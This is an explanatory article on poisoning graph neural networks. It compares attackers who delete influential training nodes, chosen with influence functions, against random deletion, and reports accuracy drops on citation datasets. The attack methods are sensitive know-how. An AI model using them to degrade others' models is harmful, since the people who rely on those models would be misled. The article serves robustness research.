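# Data poisoning attacks on graph neural networks: removing chosen nodes versus corrupting data at random

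## What is being poisoned, and what do “targeted” and “random” mean?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for linked records, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that send each other money, or people who know each other. Deleting or altering part of the graph before training is called data poisoning. Because a GNN learns from the links as well as the records, poisoning can change what it learns, including its predictions about records that nobody touched.

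An attacker may remove the nodes whose loss should hurt the model most. Damage can also happen by chance, when records go missing, links are lost or someone enters the wrong label. Comparing the two takes care because “targeted” and “5%” each have more than one meaning in this literature.

### Graphs, labels and one layer of a GNN

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge links two nodes. In fraud detection, for example, the nodes are users and the edges are transactions (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *Safety in Graph Machine Learning*). A node usually has features, a row of numbers that describes it, and may have a label, the category it belongs to (for a user, honest or fraudulent). In node classification, some labels are known and the model predicts the rest.

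A GNN works in layers. In each layer, and for every node, the model gathers the current representations of the node's neighbours, combines them with the node's own, and computes a new representation from the mixture. A representation is just a list of numbers; at the start it is the node's features. A much-used design is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. For a single node $v$, one GCN layer computes

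$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h_u^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $u$ after $l$ layers, and $h_u^{(0)}$ is its feature row. $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The sum includes $v$ itself, so $\tilde d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ plus one. $W^{(l)}$ is a table of weights adjusted in training and shared by every node. $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

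The fraction in front sets how much each neighbour counts. Suppose $v$ has three neighbours, so that $\tilde d_v = 4$. A neighbour with no other link has $\tilde d_u = 2$, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35. A hub with 99 links has $\tilde d_u = 100$, so its weight is only $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05. A hub therefore reaches many nodes but contributes little to each.

Kipf and Welling's standard model stacks two such layers and turns the result into a probability for each class. Its prediction for a node therefore depends on everything up to two links away. Training looks for the weights that minimise

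$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,y_v}$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled training nodes and $Z_{v,y_v}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y_v$ of node $v$. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to this loss, and a confident wrong one adds a lot.

### A whole graph and very few labels

The loss sums over labelled nodes only, but computing it also uses the features and edges of the unlabelled nodes around them. In their citation experiments, Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labels per class and the features of every node. Training on a graph that already includes the nodes to be predicted is called transductive learning. It is the usual setup for the three citation networks used in much of the poisoning literature. In these networks, nodes are scientific papers, edges are citations and labels are topics.

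| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Edges | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Labelled training nodes | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Labelled share of all nodes | 5.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% |

According to *A Safe Semi-supervised Graph Convolution Network* (2022), each of Cora's 1,433 features stands for a word and is 1 if that word appears in the paper and 0 if it doesn't. PubMed, a collection of papers on diabetes, weights its 500 words by how characteristic they are of the paper. The usual split sets aside 500 nodes for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

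Labels are so scarce here that a single labelled node matters far out of proportion to its share of the graph. Each class in Cora has 20 labelled nodes, so an attacker could cut one class to 13 by deleting seven nodes, about 0.25% of the graph's total.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning changes the data before training. The alternative is evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training alone and alters the data that a finished model has to classify. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a survey, cover both with one formula. The attacker looks for an altered graph $\hat G$ that minimises

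$$\sum_{u \in V_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)_u,\, y_u\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

$V_t$ is the set of nodes that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, $f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)_u$ is the prediction for node $u$ on the altered graph, and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is a score that falls as that prediction gets worse. The second half gives the weights $\theta^*$ learned by training on a graph $G'$. The attack is evasion if $G'$ is the original graph and poisoning if $G'$ is the altered graph $\hat G$. In both cases the model makes its predictions on the altered graph, so a poisoning attack of this form combines the effects of the changed input and the changed weights.

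Poisoning is the more natural threat for node classification. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, pointed out that when the test nodes are part of the training graph, even an attack on the test nodes changes the training data, so it is unrealistic to assume the model stays fixed. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) classified most existing attacks as poisoning and noted that their node-classification experiments retrain the model after changing the data.

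Zügner and colleagues also held that poisoning is generally harder than attacking a model that is already trained. It is certainly harder to plan, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to know the effect of each candidate change, but it doesn't necessarily do less harm. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks under one protocol, allowing one change per attacked node, and scored each attack on both the fixed GCN and one retrained on the altered graph. On Cora, all seven caused more errors after retraining. For Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues had designed, the share of attacked nodes misclassified rose from 29.6% to 33.5%. On Citeseer, six of the seven caused more errors after retraining, and the seventh was almost level. Many of the gaps are only a few points, so their direction is more reliable than their exact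 size.

### What the attacker knows

The literature classifies attackers by how much information they have for planning an attack. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the model's weights, the graph, the features and the labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but can't inspect the model, so they train a substitute, called a surrogate model, plan the attack on that, and rely on the attack also damaging the real model. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but may have the graph and the features and may be able to query the model for its outputs.

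Ngo and colleagues use nearly the same three terms, but usage isn't uniform. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) applies the name “transfer-based black-box” to attacks planned on a surrogate, which Jin and colleagues would call grey-box. A claim that an attack works in the black-box setting means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker had the labels. According to *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), most published attacks need full or partial knowledge of the GNN, and only a few work with queries alone.

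An attacker's knowledge of the graph is separate from its knowledge of the model. Zügner and colleagues tested the effect of limited graph knowledge by giving Nettack only the part of the Cora graph around the node under attack. Nettack still did substantial damage with 10% of the graph when it could alter that node directly, but it needed about 75% when it could alter only other nodes.

Random corruption needs none of this, so any comparison between chosen and random damage is partly a comparison between an informed attacker and no attacker.

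### Two senses of “targeted”

In the GNN literature, “targeted” usually describes which nodes' predictions the attacker wants to spoil. Jin and colleagues call an attack targeted when $V_t$ in the formula above is a small set of test nodes, and untargeted when it contains all test nodes. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines a targeted attack more narrowly, as one aimed at a single node at a time, and contrasts it with a “global” attack on overall performance.

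In network science and everyday speech, “targeted” describes which nodes the attacker removes. A targeted deletion removes important nodes instead of arbitrary ones.

An altered node is one that the attacker deletes or changes. A victim node is one whose prediction the attacker wants to be wrong. A node can be both, but it need not be. For example, a fraudster might tamper with some hijacked accounts to get a different account misclassified. Zügner and colleagues, who give this example, use the term "direct attack" when the attacker changes only the victim and "influencer attack" when the attacker changes only other nodes.

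An attacker can carefully choose which nodes to alter without targeting any particular victim. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, using a simplified GCN as their surrogate. For each labelled training node, they estimated how much the model's loss on held-out nodes would rise if that node were removed. They then deleted the nodes with the highest estimates, trained a real GCN on what remained, and measured its accuracy over the whole test set. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also treats choosing nodes and altering them as separate steps. The attacker first selects a small set of accessible nodes, using a score that resembles Google's PageRank, then alters their features or edges.

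In the reverse case, the attacker targets a specific victim but picks the changes at random. Zügner and colleagues used such an attack as a baseline. They linked each victim to randomly chosen nodes with a different label, adding at most two more links than the victim already had, and then retrained the GCN. On their version of Cora (2,810 nodes, often called Cora-ML), the model classified 90% of the victims correctly before the attack and 61% after it. Nettack, which plans every change, left 1% correct under the same limit on the number of changes.

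That baseline, RND, is only partly random. One end of each new edge is always the victim, and the other always comes from a different class, because Zügner and colleagues assumed that links between unlike nodes would hinder the model. This assumption is reasonable in a citation network, where linked papers tend to share a topic (homophily), but it still involves planning. Their influencer attack instead picked five nodes at random from the victim's neighbourhood and then planned the changes to those five, after which 67% of the victims were still classified correctly.

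“Random”, like “targeted”, is therefore unclear unless we specify what the experimenters selected at random. Chosen deletion removes the nodes whose loss the attacker expects to do the most harm, while random deletion removes the same number of nodes picked at random. Random corruption is broader and includes changes to edges, features and labels as well as nodes.

### The same percentage, different budgets

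Every attack has a budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change. Ngo and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

where $X$ holds the features, $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and the primes mark the altered versions. With features that are 0 or 1, the left side simply counts flipped features and added or removed edges. A budget for deletions counts nodes instead, and many experiments state it as a percentage without making it obvious of what.

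On Cora, 5% of the labelled training nodes is 7 nodes, 5% of all nodes is about 135, and 5% of the edges is about 271. The feature table has some 3.9 million entries, nearly all of them zero, and 5% of those is about 194,000. The gap between node and edge counts is wider on PubMed, where 5% is 3 labelled nodes, about 986 of all nodes, or about 2,217 edges. The base for the percentage can also change within a single paper. Chen and colleagues report one attack that removes 5% of all 5,429 edges in Cora and another that removes 5% of only the 140 nodes in the training set.

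The units aren't easy to convert either. The average paper in Cora has about four links, so deleting 7 average nodes removes roughly 28 edges, or half a percent of the total. Deleting 135 nodes drawn from the whole graph, or 5% of them, removes about 530 edges, nearly 10% of the total, and on average 7 of the deleted nodes are labelled. Evidence that a model withstands the loss of 5% of its edges therefore doesn't show that it can withstand the loss of 5% of its nodes.

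The training split also matters. Ngo and colleagues train on a tenth of all nodes instead of 20 per class. On a graph of Cora's size, that gives about 271 labelled nodes, so deleting 5% of the training set removes 14 nodes. Labelled nodes are also less scarce under this split, even before any are deleted.

### Failures, hubs and connectivity

The contrast between chosen and random deletion is older than GNNs. The classic statement is *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, which Albert, Jeong and Barabási published in *Nature* in 2000. They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes had similar numbers of links. In the second, new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few large hubs and many barely connected nodes. Physicists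 call the second type scale-free.

Albert and colleagues then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of nodes at random left this length unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random had no effect, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the path length.

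Random deletion does little damage to a network with hubs because it nearly always removes one of the many minor nodes, and few paths run through those. In the first network, where the nodes are all much alike, Albert and colleagues found no substantial difference between removing nodes at random and removing them by number of links. The gap between chosen and random deletion therefore comes from inequality among the nodes.

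That much should carry over to GNNs. The numbers don't, because they measure connectivity, not the accuracy of a trained model. These networks have no features or labels, and no model is trained on them. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, states that it covers only the topological side of robustness, and it calls a network error tolerant if most of the nodes remain connected in one giant cluster after the removals.

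A GNN might still work after such a break-up. A two-layer GCN uses only information from within two links of the node it classifies, so a graph could split into several large pieces while most nodes kept the neighbours that their predictions depend on. A GNN can also fail without a break-up. Deleting seven ordinary labelled papers from Cora would barely lengthen the paths between the rest, but it would remove a twentieth of the model's training examples. Only experiments on trained models can show whether the nodes that hold a network together are also the ones whose loss harms a model most.

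## What changes in a trained model when a node is deleted?

Deleting a node can harm a GNN in two ways. If the node has a label, the model loses a training example. Labelled or not, the node also stops passing its features to its neighbours, which changes their representations and those of nodes further away. Training on the remaining graph then produces different weights, and the model's inputs may also differ when it makes predictions.

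### The lost example and the lost messages

The first route is the same in any kind of machine learning. The training loss has one term per labelled node, so deleting a labelled node removes its term, and training then fits the weights to the remaining terms. How far the weights move depends partly on how well the model already fitted the deleted node. With the loss given earlier, a node's pull on the weights is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives its correct label. The gap is 0.01 for a node at 0.99 and 0.4 for a node at 0.6, so with similar features the second node pulls about forty times as hard.

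The second route exists only because the data form a graph. Chen and colleagues split it into two effects. The deleted node's features no longer reach its neighbours, and those neighbours now have fewer links, which raises the weights on their remaining edges. In the earlier example, node $v$ has three neighbours that have no other links. Deleting one neighbour lowers $\tilde d_v$ from 4 to 3 and raises the weight of each of the other two from 0.35 to $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41. The weight of $v$'s own features rises from a quarter to a third.

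Deleting a node can affect representations one link further away than the node's own features reached, because the deletion also changes how much its neighbours count. In a two-layer model, features travel two links, so the neighbours' features reach nodes up to three links from the deleted node, and the representations of those nodes can change. If every labelled node is further away than that, deleting an unlabelled node does not affect training, though it may still change predictions for nearby nodes.

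Deleting a labelled node removes both a training label and the features the node passes to its neighbours, while deleting an unlabelled node removes only the features, as Chi, Jin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation*. They estimated the value of each node in six graphs, deleted the nodes from most to least valuable, and retrained the model after each deletion. When they ranked both kinds of node together, accuracy fell steeply and then levelled off, because most of the labelled nodes were deleted early and a GNN can't learn to classify from unlabelled nodes alone.

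Chi and colleagues therefore tested the unlabelled nodes separately. Deleting the top 10–20% of them markedly lowered accuracy. The test nodes were in a separate graph, so the missing messages could affect test predictions only by changing the model's weights. Accuracy recovered somewhat towards the end of the run, because messages from the last nodes deleted had been reducing it.

Many messages are also redundant. In another test, Chi and colleagues removed every edge from the Cora training graph, then restored them in order of estimated value. Restoring the first 8% matched the full graph's accuracy, and restoring 10% gave an accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 71.3% for the full graph.

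### A graph small enough to retrain by hand

Suppose each node has a single number as its feature, shown in parentheses. Class A has two linked, labelled nodes, a1 (0) and a2 (4). Class B also has two linked, labelled nodes, b1 (6) and b2 (10). An unlabelled node u (0) is linked to a test node t (7), and a second test node s (4.5) has no links. Both test nodes belong to class A.

The model replaces each node's number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. It then takes the mean of each class's labelled nodes and puts the boundary halfway between the two means. It assigns nodes below the boundary to class A and nodes above it to class B. If one class has no labelled nodes left, the model assigns every node to the other class.

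Before any deletion, a1 and a2 both average to 2, and b1 and b2 to 8, so the boundary is 5. The test node t averages to 3.5 and s stays at 4.5, so the model classifies both correctly. Deleting one node at a time and retraining gives the following.

| Deleted | Mean of A | Mean of B | Boundary | t | s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 100% |
| a1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 100% |
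| a2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5, wrong | 50% |
| b1 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 100% |
| b2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5, wrong | 50% |
| u | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7, wrong | 4.5 | 50% |

A random deletion leaves an average accuracy of 70%, and the worst deletion leaves 50%.

Deleting a2 does damage only because a1 no longer receives a2's message. If a2 lost only its label, a1 would still average to 2 and the boundary would stay at 5. Deleting a2 drops a1 to 0, which moves the boundary below s. Deleting u does damage without changing the trained model. The boundary stays at 5, but t loses the neighbour that lowered its number.

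There are ten ways to delete two nodes.

| Deleted | Boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 | None, everything goes to B | 0% |
| a1 and b1 | 7 | 100% |
| a1 and b2 | 5 | 100% |
| a1 and u | 6 | 50% |
| a2 and b1 | 5 | 100% |
| a2 and b2 | 3 | 0% |
| a2 and u | 4 | 0% |
| b1 and b2 | None, everything goes to A | 100% |
| b1 and u | 6 | 50% |
| b2 and u | 4 | 0% |

Here the average is 50% and the worst case is 0%. Deleting a1 alone causes no errors and deleting a2 alone makes one prediction wrong, but deleting both removes all of class A's labels and makes both predictions wrong. Adding the separate effects would wrongly predict no change, because deleting a1 moves the boundary up by 1 and deleting a2 moves it down by 1.

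As long as each class keeps a label, the boundary shifts in this example add up exactly, but the errors don't. Deleting a2 or b2 alone misclassifies only s, while deleting both moves the boundary far enough to misclassify t as well. Deleting b1 after a2 corrects the error on s, because the two shifts cancel.

If an attacker ranks the nodes by the harm caused by deleting each one alone, a2, b2 and u tie for first, and deleting any two of them reduces accuracy to zero. This simple ranking therefore works here, even though it gives no reason to pick a1. Wiping out a class is also much easier when it has two labels instead of the usual 20.

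### A GNN without non-linear steps

Real graphs need a faster method than retraining by hand, and it helps to start from a simpler model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed the non-linear function between the layers of a GCN. The layers' weight tables then collapse into one, and the whole model, called simple graph convolution (SGC), becomes

$$\hat Y = \text{softmax}\big(S^K X\, \Theta\big), \qquad S = \tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A\, \tilde D^{-1/2}$$

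$X$ is the table of features. $\tilde A$ has a 1 for every edge and a 1 on the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour, and $\tilde D$ holds the counts $\tilde d_v$. They combine to form $S$, which has the same edge weights as in a GCN. Multiplying by $S$ averages each node's features with its neighbours' once, and multiplying by $S^K$ does so $K$ times. $\Theta$ is the single table of trained weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

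The product $Z = S^K X$ contains nothing that needs training, so the model can compute it once at the start. The rest of the model is logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on the smoothed features. On the citation networks, SGC is about as accurate as a GCN. Wu and colleagues measured 81.0% on Cora against 81.4% for a GCN, 71.9% against 70.9% on Citeseer, and 78.9% against 79.0% on PubMed. But on a quantum-chemistry dataset, SGC's error was three times that of a more advanced GNN.

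SGC makes the effect of a deletion much easier to define. Its loss is convex, and with a small penalty on large weights it has exactly one lowest point, so retraining after a deletion leads to one set of weights. An ordinary GCN can end up with different weights when training starts from a different random point, even on identical data, which makes it harder to tell which changes the deletion caused. SGC also separates the two routes, because lost messages change $Z$ and a lost example removes a term from the loss.

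### Estimating a deletion without retraining

*DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) notes that retraining after each candidate deletion takes a lot of computation, even for moderate-sized graphs. An influence function uses the existing trained model to estimate the result of retraining. Statisticians developed the idea for independent records, and Chen and colleagues extended it to nodes and edges using simple graph convolution (SGC).

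Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v \in V_L} \ell(z_v, y_v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled training nodes, $z_v$ is the row of $Z$ for node $v$, $\ell$ is the loss on one node, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. At the minimum the slope of this function is zero.

Now reduce the weight of node $i$'s term by a small amount $\epsilon$. The slope at the old minimum is no longer zero, because a bit of node $i$'s pull is missing. If the loss curves with $H$, its table of second derivatives, then the slope at a nearby point $\hat\theta + \Delta\theta$ is roughly $H\Delta\theta - \epsilon\nabla\ell(z_i, y_i)$. Setting this to zero gives

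$$\Delta\theta \approx \epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i, y_i)$$

Choosing $\epsilon = 1/N$ removes the term entirely. That covers the lost example.

For the lost messages, let $\delta_j$ be the change in node $j$'s representation when node $i$ disappears from the graph. These changes are the rows of

$$\Delta(-v_i) = \big[S(-v_i)^K - S^K\big] X$$

where $S(-v_i)$ is the table of edge weights recomputed without node $i$. Chen and colleagues treat each changed representation as a swap. The example $(z_j, y_j)$ leaves the training set, and $(z_j + \delta_j, y_j)$ enters it with the same label. Each swap then contributes a pair of terms like the one above, with opposite signs. Putting the two routes together gives

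$$\Delta\theta(-v_i) \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{i \in V_L}\nabla\ell(z_i, y_i) \;-\! \sum_{j \in V_L,\, j \neq i}\!\big(\nabla\ell(z_j + \delta_j, y_j) - \nabla\ell(z_j, y_j)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the lost example. The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{i \in V_L}$ is 1 if node $i$ is a labelled training node and 0 otherwise, so this term vanishes for unlabelled nodes. The sum is the effect of the lost messages, and only labelled nodes whose representations change contribute to it. $H^{-1}$ converts a change in pull into a change in weights, with larger movements in directions where the loss is flat. (Chen and colleagues print a minus sign before the first term and leave out the factor $1/N$. The derivation needs a plus there, and their own error bound for nodes combines the two parts with the signs used here.)

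An attacker cares more about how much a deletion harms the model's performance than about how it changes the weights. If deleting node $v_i$ changes the weights by $\Delta\theta(-v_i)$, the loss $f$ on a set of held-out nodes changes by an estimated $\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \Delta\theta(-v_i)$. A positive value means the deletion should make the model worse.

Chen and colleagues scored every edge of Cora in 25 seconds with the influence function and in 371 seconds by retraining. On PubMed, the influence function took 35 seconds and retraining took 900.

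### How close the estimates come

Chen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between the estimated and the actual change in weights. For the deletion of an edge, let $g$ be the size of the total change in pull from all the labelled nodes whose representations shift, and let $C$ limit how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. In logistic regression with many features, a single example curves the loss in only a few directions, and the bound then reduces to

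$$\text{error} \le \frac{C g^2}{\lambda^3} + \frac{g}{\lambda}$$

The version for nodes adds similar terms for the lost training example. The estimates should therefore be more accurate when a deletion changes few representations and when the penalty $\lambda$ is large. Halving $\lambda$ multiplies the first term by eight and doubles the second.

This bound doesn't show that the errors are small. On the same scale, the estimated change can be no larger than $g/\lambda$, so an error as large as the whole estimate would still satisfy the bound. The evidence that the estimates are accurate comes instead from comparing them with the results of retraining.

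Chen and colleagues compared estimated and actual effects on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. They deleted nodes and edges, retrained SGC each time, and recorded the change in loss on the validation nodes. To isolate the first route, they also removed a node's loss term while leaving every representation unchanged. The rank correlations between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.847 to 0.981, where 1 means that both rank the deletions identically. On Citeseer, the correlation for edges fell as they weakened the penalty, as the bound predicts. Edges between well-connected nodes had less influence and smaller errors, which fits the low weight that a GCN gives to each edge of a well-connected node.

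A rank correlation measures the order of the effects and not their size. For planning an attack the order matters most.

They also found that a small proportion of edges accounts for most of the influence. Some edges have negative influence, meaning the model should improve without them. Deleting the edges with the most negative estimated influence raised SGC's test accuracy from 81.0% to 82.0% on Cora, from 71.9% to 73.7% on Citeseer, and from 78.9% to 79.7% on PubMed. A random deletion can therefore remove an edge that has little or no effect on the model, or even one that was harming it.

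### Deleting many nodes at once

Attackers usually delete more than one node. Chen and colleagues assume that the estimated influence of deleting several nodes is the sum of their separate influences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation, not from retraining itself. The estimate treats the curvature $H$ as fixed, but each deletion changes how strongly the weights respond to the next one.

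A second reason, specific to graphs, is that two deleted nodes may share a neighbour, and their combined effect on that neighbour's remaining edges isn't the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example with three neighbours, the first deletion raises the weight of a remaining edge from 0.35 to 0.41, and the second raises it to 0.5.

For models trained on unlinked data, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the effect of removing a large group, as predicted by influence functions, correlated well with the actual effect, even when the errors in its predicted size were large. Their theoretical analysis showed that this correlation need not hold in general.

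Chen and colleagues deleted random groups of 2 to 350 edges from Cora, repeating this 5,000 times for each group size. The estimated effects stayed highly correlated with the actual effects, but increasingly understated them as the groups grew. An attacker's choices are more likely to share a class or a neighbourhood, so random groups may be an easier test of additivity than an attack.

The alternative is to value each node in many contexts. Chi and colleagues build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They start from an empty training set, add pieces of the graph in a random order, record the change in accuracy with each addition, and average over many orders. In the small example, such a method would give a1 credit in the orders where it is added before a2, whereas leave-one-out, which only deletes nodes from the complete graph, gives it none. Deleting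 unlabelled nodes by their method's ranking reduced accuracy more than deleting them by the leave-one-out ranking. However, their method needs much more computation. One order on Cora takes 2,241 retrainings, or 756 with shortcuts, and the values took 325 orders to stabilise.

### Models with non-linear steps

Most GNNs in use have non-linear steps and a non-convex loss. Chen and colleagues noted that their formula could be extended to such models, but that the error bound would generally not hold. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for these models that handles added edges as well as deleted ones.

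They changed the question slightly. Instead of asking where training from scratch would end, they ask how the current weights would shift if they had to suit the altered graph while staying close to where they are, both in their values and in the predictions they give. This has a usable answer even when the loss has many low points. For deleting the edge between nodes $p$ and $q$, the estimated change in any measure $f$ of the model's performance is

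$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla_\theta f^\top M^{-1}\sum_{v \in V_L}\big(\nabla\ell(h_v) - \nabla\ell(h'_v)\big) \;-\; \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{pq}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{qp}}\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ and $h'_v$ are the model's outputs for node $v$ with and without the edge, both computed with the current weights. $M$ is an approximation of the curvature table $H$ that always has an inverse, and it is used in place of $H$. Apart from this substitution, the first part closely resembles the message term in Chen and colleagues' formula.

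The second part, which is new, measures how $f$ changes when the edge is removed but the weights stay fixed. Node u in the small example shows why this part is needed. Neither u nor its neighbour t has a link to a labelled node, so Chen and colleagues' formula gives u an influence of zero, yet the model makes one fewer correct prediction when u is deleted. On Cora, Heo and colleagues found that the two parts were similar in size and only weakly correlated, so neither can replace the other.

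One study compared estimated and actual effects on a four-layer GCN. Two of its measures describe the representations directly: how much a node's representation depends on distant nodes, and how much the representations of linked nodes differ. For these, the earlier method's correlations on Cora were only 0.09 and 0.14, while the new method's were as high as 0.95. Correlations on two other GNN designs were above 0.8. The comparison favours the new method because its "actual" effect came from fine-tuning the existing model towards the same objective that the formula approximates, whereas the earlier method's came from retraining on the altered graph. A correlation of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that the estimate would match a fresh training run that closely.

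Heo and colleagues also added 10, 20 or 100 edges to Cora at once and measured the loss on validation nodes. The estimates became less accurate as the number of edges grew, but the correlation was still 0.84 with 100 edges, a little under 2% of Cora's total.

Finally, they used the estimates to attack a GCN, adding and deleting the edges that should raise the validation loss most. They compared this attack with the earlier influence method, DICE (which removes edges within classes and adds edges between them), and PRBCD (which follows the gradient of the loss). When each attack could change up to 5% of the edges, test accuracy was as follows.

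| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.0% | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| Earlier influence method | 80.6% | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| DICE | 80.0% | 68.1% | 73.5% |
| PRBCD | 78.7% | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| Heo and colleagues | 78.4% | 65.1% | 69.9% |

The new attack did the most damage on all three graphs, but it beat PRBCD by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, and on Cora and PubMed the difference is within the variation between repeated runs. It is less clear why the earlier method failed. Chen and colleagues had reported much larger losses from their edge deletions on a GCN, so differences in the model or the implementation may partly explain the gap.

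All of these tests alter edges. Deleting a node removes all its edges and, if the node is labeled, a training example too. Heo and colleagues didn't test that combination. For node deletion, the direct comparisons with retraining are still those Chen and colleagues made on SGC, deleting one node at a time.

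## How much more damage does deleting chosen nodes do than deleting random ones?

Deleting chosen nodes lowered accuracy by between 0 and about 22 percentage points more than deleting random ones in the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier. They deleted the labelled nodes with the highest estimated influence and then trained a GCN. They compared this with deleting the same number of nodes either at random or in order of degree (the number of links), starting with the best connected. They ran the test on three citation networks and averaged the test accuracy over 25 runs.

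| Graph (accuracy before deletion) | Labelled nodes deleted | Random | Highest degree | Highest influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (81.1%) | 7 (5%) | 80.4% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| | 14 (10%) | 80.3% | 78.7% | 59.8% |
| | 21 (15%) | 80.2% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Citeseer (70.1%) | 6 (5%) | 70.6% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| | 12 (10%) | 69.0% | 68.3% | 65.5% |
| | 18 (15%) | 69.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| PubMed (79.8%) | 3 (5%) | 78.9% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
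| | 6 (10%) | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| | 9 (15%) | 77.3% | 77.4% | 75.2% |

On Cora, deleting even 21 labelled nodes at random lowers accuracy by less than one point. Deleting the 7 most influential nodes lowers it by 6.4 points, which is 64 more mistakes on the 1,000 test papers, or about nine for each node deleted. Deleting 21 chosen nodes lowers accuracy by 22.3 points more than deleting 21 at random.

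The results on the other two graphs are quite different. On Citeseer, the gap is only 1.1 points at 5%, and deleting by degree does as much damage as deleting by influence. The gap grows to 3.5 points at 10% and 13.1 at 15%. On PubMed, there is no gap at 5%, and the gap is 2.4 points at 10% and 2.1 at 15%.

Chen and colleagues give no measure of spread for the 25 runs, but the averages look noisy. On Citeseer, accuracy is higher after deleting 6 random nodes than after deleting none. On PubMed, it is 0.7 points higher after deleting 6 random nodes than after deleting 3. Differences below about one point therefore mean little. The PubMed gaps at 10% and 15% are probably real, but they are small.

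Chen and colleagues describe removing nodes “from the training set”, which could mean that the nodes left the graph or that they only lost their labels. Their influence estimate assumes that the nodes left the graph. They also don't say whether each of the 25 runs drew a new random set. If all 25 used the same one, the figures for random deletion depend on which nodes that set happened to contain.

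To estimate influence, the attacker needs to know the training labels and the labels of the 500 validation nodes, which the model never trains on.

### Did the attack wipe out a class?

If each of Cora's seven classes has 20 labelled nodes, an attacker who deletes 21 nodes could remove every label of one class. The model would then have no examples of that class and would misclassify nearly all the papers in it. Random deletion almost never does this, because 21 random deletions take about three labels from each class.

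Chen and colleagues don't report the classes of the nodes they deleted, so we can only infer whether this happened. But the budgets limit how many labels a class could have lost. If every deletion falls on one class, the labels left in that class are as follows.

| | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 15% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Citeseer | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| PubMed | 17 | 14 | 11 |

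Erasing every label in a class is possible only on Cora at 15%. But most of the damage on Cora already occurs at 10%, when every class must still have at least 6 labels. Going from 14 deletions to 21 lowers accuracy by only another 1.9 points, so erasing a whole class can't be the main explanation for the damage.

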